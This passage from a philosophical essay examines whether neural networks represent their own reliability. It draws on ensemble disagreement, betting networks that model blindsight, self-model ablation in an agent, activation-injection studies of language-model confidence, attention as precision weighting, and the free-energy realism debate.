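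Designers can add this to the variance from the second output. If each network also gives a variance of 9, the total variance is 9 + 4.4 = 13.4. Engineers call the 9 aleatoric uncertainty, which is noise that more data would not remove, and the 4.4 epistemic uncertainty, which is lack of knowledge.

The ensemble's disagreement follows internal noise. If an engineer adds independent noise with variance 4 to each prediction, the expected disagreement rises by 3.2, to 7.6. (It rises by less than 4 because the noise also shifts the average.) But none of the five networks contains this number or has access to the other networks' answers. The disagreement is a second-order statistic, like the scatter of the greenhouse thermometer's readings, which would also increase if its sensor corroded. So a number can follow internal noise without being a representation.

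If another program computes the disagreement and passes uncertain cases to a human forecaster, the larger system does have a vehicle that represents something about the networks' predictions. But this content need not imply that any prediction is wrong, just as saying that prices in a shop vary a lot doesn't imply that any price is wrong. Conversely, five networks trained on data from a gauge that read 2 units too high would agree closely and all be wrong.

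### Networks that bet on another network's answers

In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton trained a network on family relationships, for example to answer "Roberto" when given "Maria" and "wife". Some of its hidden units came to distinguish Italians from English people, although nothing in the input marked nationality. Cleeremans, Timmermans and Pasquali (2007), in *Consciousness and metarepresentation*, point out that this network is sensitive to nationality but can use the distinction only to answer questions about relatives. They addressed this with a second network that observes the first.

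In one of their simulations, the first network learned to name digits drawn as on a digital watch. A second network received the activity of the first network's 100 hidden units and learned to bet high if the first network's answer would be right and low if it would be wrong. Its bets got worse for about 40 passes through the digits, until they were at chance, and then improved.

A network that ignored the hidden units could produce the same curve. When the first network is right 10 per cent of the time, always betting low succeeds 90 per cent of the time. When it is right half the time, no fixed bet does better than chance, and as it improves further, always betting high succeeds more often. Cleeremans and colleagues report that the second network mostly bet low at first and high later, and that it performed at chance when the first network was right about half the time. The curve is therefore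 weak evidence that the second network was judging individual answers.

In *Know thyself*, Pasquali, Timmermans and Cleeremans (2010) used a different design to model GY, a patient with blindsight who had bet on where a stimulus was. Their first network learned to reproduce its input. A layer of comparator units subtracted each output from the corresponding input, and the second network learned to bet from these differences. The researchers imitated blindsight by adding noise to the input, and measured the proportion of advantageous bets, meaning high bets on right answers and low bets on wrong ones. The networks were right about equally often with clear and noisy inputs, but 66 per cent of their bets were advantageous with a clear input and 48.5 per cent with a noisy one.

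The published figures also allow a comparison of the bets after right and wrong answers.

| | Right answers (%) | High bets after right answers (%) | High bets after wrong answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GY, faint stimuli | 74 | 16 | 23 |
| GY, clear stimuli | 90 | 80 | 20 |
| Networks, noisy input | 78.5 | 37 | 9 |
| Networks, clear input | 80 | 63 | 23 |

With faint stimuli, GY's bets did not distinguish his right answers from his wrong ones, whereas the networks' bets still distinguished theirs when the input was noisy. A standard measure of how well bets separate right from wrong answers, adjusted for general caution, is about 1.0 for the noisy input and 1.1 for the clear input. The noise made the networks more cautious without making them much worse at judging their answers, so the simulation reproduces the fall in advantageous bets but not GY's unusual failure to bet in line with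 his accuracy.

The same paper includes a better argument for metarepresentation. In a task with letter strings that followed hidden rules, the researchers first trained the betting network on random patterns, so it learned to tell when the first network's output matched its input, whatever the patterns. They then reset the first network and trained it on the strings, leaving the betting network unchanged. The betting network bet advantageously in 56 per cent of cases after the first network had trained briefly and in 65 per cent after longer training. Pasquali and colleagues contrast this with models in which confidence depends on the strength of the signal behind the answer, such as the model of the rat's odour judgement.

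The comparator units respond to the relation between the first network's input and its output, rather like the third neuron in Cleeremans and colleagues' three-neuron example. They are therefore good candidates for metarepresentation. When the second network instead read the first one's hidden units, in a simulated card game, Pasquali and colleagues concluded that the second network did not represent accuracy.

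Their main blindsight simulation disturbed the input, so it does not show whether the bets would follow internal noise. The bets probably would if the disturbance were in the first network's output instead, because the differences between input and output would grow. But the betting network could not distinguish noise in the comparator units from a real mismatch between input and output.

### Removing a self-model from an agent

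Phua (2025), in *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, tested what happens when an agent loses the part that monitors it. The agent moved around a small grid, saw one of two cues obscured by noise, and later reported which one. On half the trials it also gave a confidence between 0 and 1. Confidence above 0.5 counted as a bet that gained a point for a right answer and lost one for a wrong answer, and lower confidence counted as opting out.

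The agent kept the cue in a small shared memory that Phua calls a workspace. A "self-model" received 89 numbers describing the agent's memory and its intended action, including two measures of uncertainty. It learned through an output that predicted whether the agent's answer would be right. The agent based its answers on the workspace and its confidence only on the self-model.

Phua trained 20 agents from different random starts, then tested them before and after replacing the self-model's activity with zeros. Accuracy was 88.5 per cent with the self-model and 88.2 per cent without it. Phua measured how well confidence tracked accuracy as the probability that an agent is more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 0.5 if confidence carries no information. Without the self-model, this probability fell from 0.92 to 0.50.

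The fall was inevitable, because the confidence output received only zeros and so stayed at about 0.54. Phua compares the result to blindsight, but a machine with its display unplugged would also keep working without giving readings. The experiment shows that the agent can act without the self-model, which follows from how Phua connected the parts. It gives little support to the idea that monitoring needs a self-model, since a confidence output connected directly to the workspace might have worked too.

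The self-model compressed its 89 inputs into activity that varied along only about two dimensions, and this activity predicted correct answers somewhat better than a standard statistical compression of the same size did. So the self-model had learned which information mattered for accuracy. Some of that information probably came from the intended action, since an agent that strongly prefers one answer is usually right.

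Phua also switched off the workspace and left the self-model in place, which changes the agent internally but not its surroundings. Confidence no longer distinguished right answers from wrong ones (0.49), and the agent opted out on 14 per cent of trials, up from 4 per cent with the workspace intact, so it still bet on most trials. If losing the workspace reduced the agent to guessing, a good monitor would have given a confidence near 0.5 and opted out much more often.

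A further experiment came closest to the internal-noise test. Phua added noise to the workspace while agents did a memory task. Agents without a self-model fell to 75 per cent accuracy when the noise had a standard deviation of about 0.04. Agents with a self-model stayed above 80 per cent at a standard deviation of 0.5, even when Phua switched the self-model off, so its activity was not what protected them. But Phua measured accuracy, not confidence. Completing the test would require increasing the noise until these agents began to fail and checking whether their confidence fell at the same rate.

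### Confidence in language models

A language model gives a score to each possible next word and converts the scores into probabilities. Halving all the scores makes the model less confident without changing which word is most likely.

Researchers studying language models have found neurons that have roughly this effect. Such a neuron lengthens the model's final activity vector in a direction that hardly favours any word over another. The model then rescales the vector to a standard length, which shrinks the parts that do distinguish words. The neuron thus regulates confidence without taking part in the choice of a word, much as the precision of the maze agent's plans did. Whether it represents the model's reliability depends on what activates it. It might respond to a rare name in the question or to a conflict between the model's own layers, and its effect on the output would be the same.

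Engineers can also train a model to assess itself. They ask it the same question 30 times, and if 18 answers are right, they train it to report a 0.6 chance of being right. This target depends on the model, since a better model might get 27 right. But the model may learn to estimate 0.6 from the question alone, for example because questions about minor painters tend to be hard. To test this, engineers could train a different model on the same questions and targets. If it predicted the first model's success equally well, features of the questions would be enough to explain the self-assessment.

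Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, raise the further worry that a model giving such reports may be imitating the way people talk about certainty. They therefore measured internal states directly in two models, Llama (70 billion parameters) and Gemma (27 billion). Many of their questions included a false claim. For example, one claimed that George Auriol worked in London, while the model's own answer was Paris.

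At many points in the model's written reasoning, the researchers copied its internal activity into a separate run of the model, which then produced text. If the text mentioned Paris, they counted Paris as present at that point. An answer's "dominance" was the share of points at which it was present. Dominance is related to confidence. On factual questions, the difference in dominance between the two answers had a correlation of 0.73 with Llama's score for its own answer and 0.44 with Gemma's. When the researchers strengthened one answer's internal representation during the reasoning, the final scores moved in the expected direction in 67 to 85 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance.

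To test whether the models could report these states, the researchers gave them 30 questions labelled 1, 2 or 3 for low, medium or high dominance, without explaining the labels, and then asked them to label new questions. Ji-An and colleagues had adapted this method in 2025 from experiments in which people learn to control their brain activity. Chance was 33 per cent. On factual questions, Gemma was right 42 to 48 per cent of the time and Llama 46 to 54 per cent. On sentences with an ambiguous pronoun, Gemma was right 39 to 43 per cent of the time and Llama was close to chance.

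These scores do not show that the models were reading their own states, because the wording of a question also predicts dominance. Gemma's own answer was usually dominant when the question mentioned the wrong answer neutrally (a median difference of +0.34), and the wrong answer was usually dominant when the question asserted it (−0.35). A model could therefore score above chance by noticing whether the question contained a false claim.

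To avoid this problem, the researchers next kept the text of each question the same and injected activity that represented the wrong answer. On factual questions, this raised the share of cases in which Gemma labelled the wrong answer's dominance as high from 17 to 47 per cent, and in Llama from 7 to 24 per cent. The labels for the model's own answer moved the other way, with Llama's share of low labels rising from 23 to 73 per cent, so the injection had not simply made the models give higher numbers. With ambiguous pronouns, the results were weaker for Gemma, and Llama's labels did not change, perhaps because its dominance scores hardly varied there.

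So the models' reports depend on internal activity and not only on the question. This is better evidence than any of the betting experiments provides, but it has two possible explanations. The injected activity may have made the model process the question as if it mentioned London more emphatically, so that it correctly reported on a question it had misread. Or the model may have a state about its own activity and base its report on that. The researchers could check by also asking what the question claimed. If a model described the text correctly but still reported high dominance for London, its report would be hard to explain without such a state.

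The intervention also changed which answer the model represented, whereas internal noise changes how reliable its processing is. A model's report might track the answer it represents without tracking that reliability. An engineer could test this by keeping the question the same, adding random noise to the model's activity, and comparing how often its answers became wrong with its stated confidence. Varying the strength of the noise would also show whether the model's confidence falls as far as its accuracy.

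Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues present their study as a test of an indicator of consciousness that Butlin and others proposed in 2023. The indicator requires a system to revise its beliefs in response to monitoring them. The labelling task shows at most that the models can monitor their beliefs when an experimenter asks them to, and the researchers acknowledge that it is still unclear how monitoring might update beliefs.

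### Attention weights as precisions

Language models are usually transformers, networks in which each position in a text collects information from other positions through attention. Friston's account of the brain ties attention to precision, and the mathematics of a transformer's attention weights partly matches that of precisions.

Attention gives each position i a score zᵢ and a value vᵢ, which is a list of numbers. Its output is a weighted average of the values:

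output = sum of exp(zᵢ) × vᵢ / sum of exp(zᵢ)

The best way to combine several independent estimates of one quantity is also a weighted average, in which each weight is a precision:

best estimate = sum of pᵢ × vᵢ / sum of pᵢ

Attention weights equal precision weights if exp(zᵢ), the exponential of the score for value i, is the precision of that value. Suppose two gauges measure the same quantity and read 14 and 10, with variances of 1 and 4. Their precisions are 1 and 0.25, so the weights are 0.8 and 0.2 and the best estimate is 13.2, as in the earlier example where one of these numbers was a prior expectation. Attention with scores of 0 and ln 0.25 = −1.39 gives the same result.

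But any set of positive weights can be written in this form, so the match is easy to obtain. The match also covers only relative precision. If the variances were 100 and 400 instead of 1 and 4, the weights would still be 0.8 and 0.2, but the precision of the estimate would fall from 1.25 to 0.0125. Attention's output does not include this total precision, so a later layer could not recover the reliability of the average from it.

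The match is informative only if the values really are estimates of the same thing and the scores follow their reliability. If they do, doubling the first gauge's variance to 2 should lower its score by ln 2 = 0.69 and its weight from 0.8 to 0.67. A network trained to combine gauges might learn to do this. In ordinary text, the values often aren't estimates of one quantity. In "The bee landed on the flower because it had pollen", attention from "it" has to favour one of the two nouns, and averaging their values would not give a better estimate of either.

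For such cases, a different match works better. Suppose the network assumes that "it" refers to one of the nouns, and that each noun would produce a query (the list of numbers used to find words relevant to "it") scattered around that noun's key. If the scatter is bell-shaped and the prior probabilities are suitable, each noun's attention weight equals the posterior probability that "it" refers to that noun. The precision is the number that multiplies all the scores, and doubling it sharpens the weights, just as a precision of 2 sharpened the woman's likelihood on the pier.

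In a standard transformer this multiplier is a constant set by the dimension of the key vectors, so it cannot represent anything about the current text. However, scaling up a query vector has the same effect as raising the multiplier, so a trained model could vary its precision by varying the size of its queries. But training on text need not make that size track the reliability of anything.

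## Whether free-energy models describe real internal representations

Attention weights are easy to describe as precisions because any set of positive weights can be described that way. Critics have a similar worry about the free-energy principle, which describes every system that maintains itself as minimising free energy. A thrown ball follows the path that its equation of motion specifies, but the ball does not contain the equation. Perhaps a brain minimises free energy only in this sense, and the generative model is only part of the scientist's description of it.

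Van Es and Hipolito (2020), in *Free-Energy Principle, Computationalism and Realism*, distinguish realism, the view that systems literally implement and use the statistical models that the theory ascribes to them, from instrumentalism, the view that scientists use these models as tools to describe the systems. Van Es and Hipolito call realism unwarranted and incoherent, and van Es (2020) also defends instrumentalism in *Living models or life modelled*. Hohwy takes a realist view, on which the brain uses statistical models of the world, noise and uncertainty.

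### Doing a representation's job

Calling something a prediction does not show that it is a representation. Burr and Jones (2016), in *The Body as Laboratory*, point out that cows sitting in a field may predict rain because the two go together, but their sitting does not represent rain. Predictive coding networks do more than this, because they compute a number and subtract it from an activity level, but that number might still be only a step in a causal process.

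In 2007, the philosopher William Ramsey proposed a test he called the job description challenge. Anyone who calls an internal state a representation has to show that it does a representation's job in the system. A fuel gauge passes because it shows the driver how much fuel is left. Frogs have cells that fire when a bug is near and make the tongue snap at it. Scientists often say that these cells represent bugs, but Ramsey argues that they only trigger the snap. According to *Moderate Predictive Processing*, both sides of the dispute about predictive processing accept his test.

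Gładziejewski (2015), in *Predictive coding and representationalism*, makes the main case that generative models pass. He compares them with an ordinary map, which has four relevant features:

- Its structure resembles the terrain, and its usefulness depends on that resemblance.
- It guides its user's actions.
- It works when the terrain is out of sight.
- Its user can discover that it is wrong, for example by getting lost.

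He requires all four because some are too easy to satisfy on their own. For example, a key works only if its shape matches the lock, but nobody thinks that the key represents the lock.

A generative model resembles the world in its probabilities. If tigers usually have stripes and rarely turn out to be plush toys, an accurate model gives a high probability to stripes when there is a tiger, and a low probability to "toy" before the animal comes into view. The model should also capture how things affect one another over time, such as how people react to tigers. It guides action, so someone who mistakes a live tiger for a toy will act badly. It predicts what will happen next, before the input arrives, and Gładziejewski thinks, with less certainty, that it may also work with no input at all, as in dreams. Actions based on a bad model tend to produce large prediction errors, which reveal that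 something is wrong.

This is a good argument for realism about a system that really has such a model. It also supports first-order content, because the model resembles the causal structure of the environment. Pain and Mann attribute a similar view to Alex Kiefer and Hohwy, and accept the resemblance account for models but add a separate one for signals. In *What are the contents of representations in predictive processing?*, Wiese also accepts that predictive processing posits real representations, and asks what their contents are.

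A learned precision does reasonably well on the same test. A single variance has no internal structure that could resemble anything, but a network with three gauges has three variances, and their order can match the order of the gauges' noise levels. The network uses these variances to weight its errors and already has them before the next reading arrives. If a variance is too low, the squared errors exceed it and push it up.

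However, discovering an error doesn't reveal its source. Gładziejewski notes that a traveller may get lost because the map is wrong or because she is wrong about where she is on it, and she cannot tell which just from being lost. Similarly, large errors may come from a noisy river, a faulty gauge or a bad prediction. So a variance can function as a representation while its content remains unclear.

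### The boundary around a system

Instrumentalists have focused their case on Markov blankets, the boundaries that free-energy theorists use to separate a system from its surroundings. The term comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on Bayesian networks, diagrams with arrows from causes to effects. A variable's Markov blanket consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. Once we know their values, we can learn nothing more about the variable from the rest of the diagram.

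Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues, in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, call this original notion a "Pearl blanket". It belongs to a model, so a scientist can use it without claiming that the world contains such a boundary. They use "Friston blanket" for a real boundary between an agent and its environment. They object that free-energy theorists move from Pearl blankets to Friston blankets as if the mathematics justified it.

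They illustrate the difference with the knee-jerk reflex. Neurons in the spinal cord make the leg kick if a doctor's hammer strikes the knee or the brain sends a command. Suppose each happens on one occasion in ten, independently, and either is enough to make the neurons fire. If we know only that the neurons fired, the probability of a command is 0.1/0.19, or 53 per cent. If we also learn that the hammer struck, it falls back to 10 per cent. Because knowing about the hammer changes the probability of a command even when we know the neurons fired, the hammer belongs to the command's Markov blanket. If the blanket were the boundary of the agent, the doctor's hammer would be part of the patient's interface with the world.

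The blanket also depends on how much detail the scientist includes. The hammer stretches a muscle, which sends a signal to the spinal cord. If we add that signal to the diagram, it replaces the hammer in the blanket, although nothing about the patient has changed. Bruineberg and colleagues conclude that blankets cannot settle where an agent ends without further philosophical premises.

A layered network also has no obvious boundary. If we treat the input layer of a ten-layer predictive coding network as external, the other nine layers still minimise prediction error, with that layer's activity as their input. We could equally draw the boundary one layer further in. Burr and Jones discuss this difficulty for brains and report that Hohwy gives priority to the boundary around the whole brain. The choice of boundary affects whether a state in layer 3 that tracks layer 1 counts as being about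 the system or about its surroundings.

These arguments show that a theorist cannot infer a real boundary from the mathematics alone, but they do not show that there is none. Robertson, Kiverstein and Kirchhoff describe a "literalist fallacy", the mistake of inferring instrumentalism from an overly strict standard for how closely a realist's mathematics must match the world. An underground railway map with straight lines and evenly spaced stations still represents a real railway. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, similarly propose a continuum between instrumental and realist uses instead of a sharp division. This seems right for boundaries, since a cell membrane is a much better candidate for a real boundary than a line through the middle of a diagram.

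### The "as if" reply

Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022), in *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy*, reply to the charge that free-energy theorists confuse the map, their scientific model, with the territory, the system itself. They say they need to assume only that a system behaves as if it performs inference, not that it literally does. On this view, their model is a map of things that themselves act like maps of their surroundings.

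Ramstead and colleagues separate two meanings of "model". The generative model, which scientists write down, gives the joint probabilities of all the states inside and outside the system. It "need not be encoded directly in the particle or agent". The recognition model is the belief about the outside world that the system's internal states encode. Confusing the two would be a fallacy, and they accept that scientists can also mistake their own model for the true one, but they deny that the theory requires either mistake. *A framework for the use of generative modelling in non-equilibrium statistical mechanics* (2024) repeats this reply.

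The reply answers the charge of confusion, but it relies on a very weak notion of representation. For Ramstead and colleagues, a system represents a quantity if we can model it as estimating that quantity. They call this a deflated account, and describe the sense in which coupled systems model each other as "very trivial". They add that the environment also models the system, because the boundary is symmetrical. By this standard, a stone in the sun and the air around it represent each other's temperature. Neither would pass Ramsey's test, because nothing uses the stone's temperature as a guide to the air.

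If representation requires this little, so does metarepresentation, and the house whose cellar temperature tracks the hall's would have metarepresentations. A higher-order theorist who wants to explain why some states are conscious needs a stronger notion of metarepresentation.

Ramstead and colleagues also say that the free-energy principle, like calculus, has no empirical content of its own, so nobody can falsify it directly. Only particular models built with it can be wrong. We therefore can't learn from the principle whether a given system contains a precision estimate.

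### What follows for self-representation

Suppose that instrumentalists are right about some system. The following argument then seems to rule out the kind of self-representation that free-energy theorists describe.

1. The generative model, including its precisions and higher levels, is only a scientist's description of the system.
2. A state can represent itself, or another state, only if it is a representation.
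3. The higher levels of the description therefore give no reason to think that the system has a state that represents itself.

One might object to the second step that a higher-order state can occur without the state it is supposed to be about, as Rosenthal says happens when dental patients report pain from a dead nerve. But the patient's higher-order thought is still a representation in the patient, and merely describing a system does not give it a higher-order representation either.

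However, this conclusion removes only one reason for believing that the system represents itself, and the system may still do so in some other way. Shea's argument that dopamine signals are metarepresentations requires only a stored expectation and a rule for changing it. The experiments that changed a language model's reports by injecting a wrong answer into its activity did not depend on the model minimising free energy. A person could accept both kinds of evidence and regard the free-energy principle as only a modeller's tool for describing the system.

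Bruineberg and colleagues allow for a position like this. Their instrumentalism concerns Markov blankets, and they describe finding out which generative model an agent uses as a project for neuroscience. They warn only that success in that project does not justify claims about real boundaries.

Defenders of self-representation can therefore give up the free-energy account, but then they can no longer argue that every system that persists has beliefs about itself, or something like them. They have to identify a particular state in a particular system and show what it does.

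Some parts of a network might also be real representations while its precisions are not. *Moderate Predictive Processing* describes a more radical reading of the theory, associated with Andy Clark and Nico Orlandi, on which only some elements of the architecture are full representations. A network's activities could represent the river while its precision only set the strength of a signal. The network would then have a real first-order model but no representation of how reliable that model is.

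### Three networks

For a built network, an engineer can check the first step of the argument by reading the code. A predictive coding network with a learned variance stores its activities, errors, weights and variance as numbers. It need not store or even calculate the free energy it minimises, because its update rules use only the other quantities. One can therefore be a realist about the variance and an instrumentalist about the free energy, even when engineers derived the network from free energy.

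We can compare this network with two others. One is a predictive coding network whose precisions are all fixed at 1, like most of those researchers have built. The other is an ordinary network that learns by backpropagation to reduce its squared error. In this example, the errors of all three have a mean square of 10, so their actual precision is 0.1.

| | Learned variance | Precision fixed at 1 | Ordinary network |
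|---|---|---|---|
| Precision in the free-energy description | 0.1 | 1 | 1, or any other constant |
| Where the network stores it | In a variable | In a constant, or nowhere | Nowhere |
| What happens to it if the errors grow | It falls | Nothing | Nothing |

The ordinary network fits a free-energy description because, when the variance is 1, the energy of an error is half its square plus a constant. Reducing the squared error is therefore the same as reducing free energy with a precision of 1.

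The network need not represent its precision as 1, because other descriptions fit its training equally well. In the free-energy description, the size of each weight change is proportional to the step size times e/v, where e is the error and v is the variance. If the error is 3, a variance of 1 with a step size of 0.01 gives 0.03, and so does a variance of 4 with a step size of 0.04. The two descriptions imply exactly the same training, and the network has no state that could favour one, so the value of 1 is part of the description rather than the network. If the network did represent its precision as 1, it would be badly wrong, since the true value is 0.1, but nothing in it could detect or correct the mistake.

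The network with fixed precisions is slightly different, because the ratio of the precisions in its layers affects its answers. With a prior mean of 10 and an observation of 14, it guesses 12 when the variances are equal, whether both are 1 or both are 4. With a prior variance of 4 and a sensory variance of 1, it would guess 13.2. The network therefore treats its two errors as equally reliable, but not as having a precision of 1 in particular.

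A network can also treat errors as equally reliable without representing them as equally reliable. One engineer might write code that multiplies every error by a stored 1, and another might leave the multiplication out. The two networks would give the same output for every input, but only the first stores anything that could represent reliability, and its 1 is there because it makes the calculation simple.

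The problem with this 1 is that it was chosen for convenience, not that it never changes. A factory may test a thermometer and print "±0.5" on its case. The label is fixed, but it represents the thermometer's accuracy, because the factory would have printed something else if the tests had gone differently. An engineer could likewise measure a gauge's noise and store the result as a constant. Unlike this 1, that constant would be a good candidate for a representation.

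The network with a learned variance has the clearest representational vehicle. With a prior mean of 10, a prior variance of 4 and an observation of 14, the network's guess moves from 11.1 to 13.2 if an engineer changes its sensory variance from 10 to 1. If the network then keeps learning from errors of the same size as before, the variance climbs back towards 10. An instrumentalist is therefore mistaken to say that this network's precision exists only in the scientist's description, because the variance is a real part of the network that guides its guesses and is corrected by its errors.

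Reading the code does not show what the number represents, because the network would run identically whether the engineer named the variable "sensor_noise" or "self_doubt". A value of 10 could still come from any of the sources in the river example.

A network can also contain a vehicle that its code doesn't show. Suppose the ordinary network receives a gauge reading and a signal for fog, and learns to estimate the river's true level. As in the earlier example, the best estimate for a reading of 14 is 13.2 in clear weather and 10.8 in fog. To learn the task well, the network would have to give the reading less weight in fog, so its hidden units would need to carry something that varies with the gauge's reliability. The engineer never wrote a variable for this, and the free-energy description with a precision of 1 leaves it out. To find it, she would have to examine the trained network's activity,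 then change that activity to see whether the weight on the gauge changed with it.
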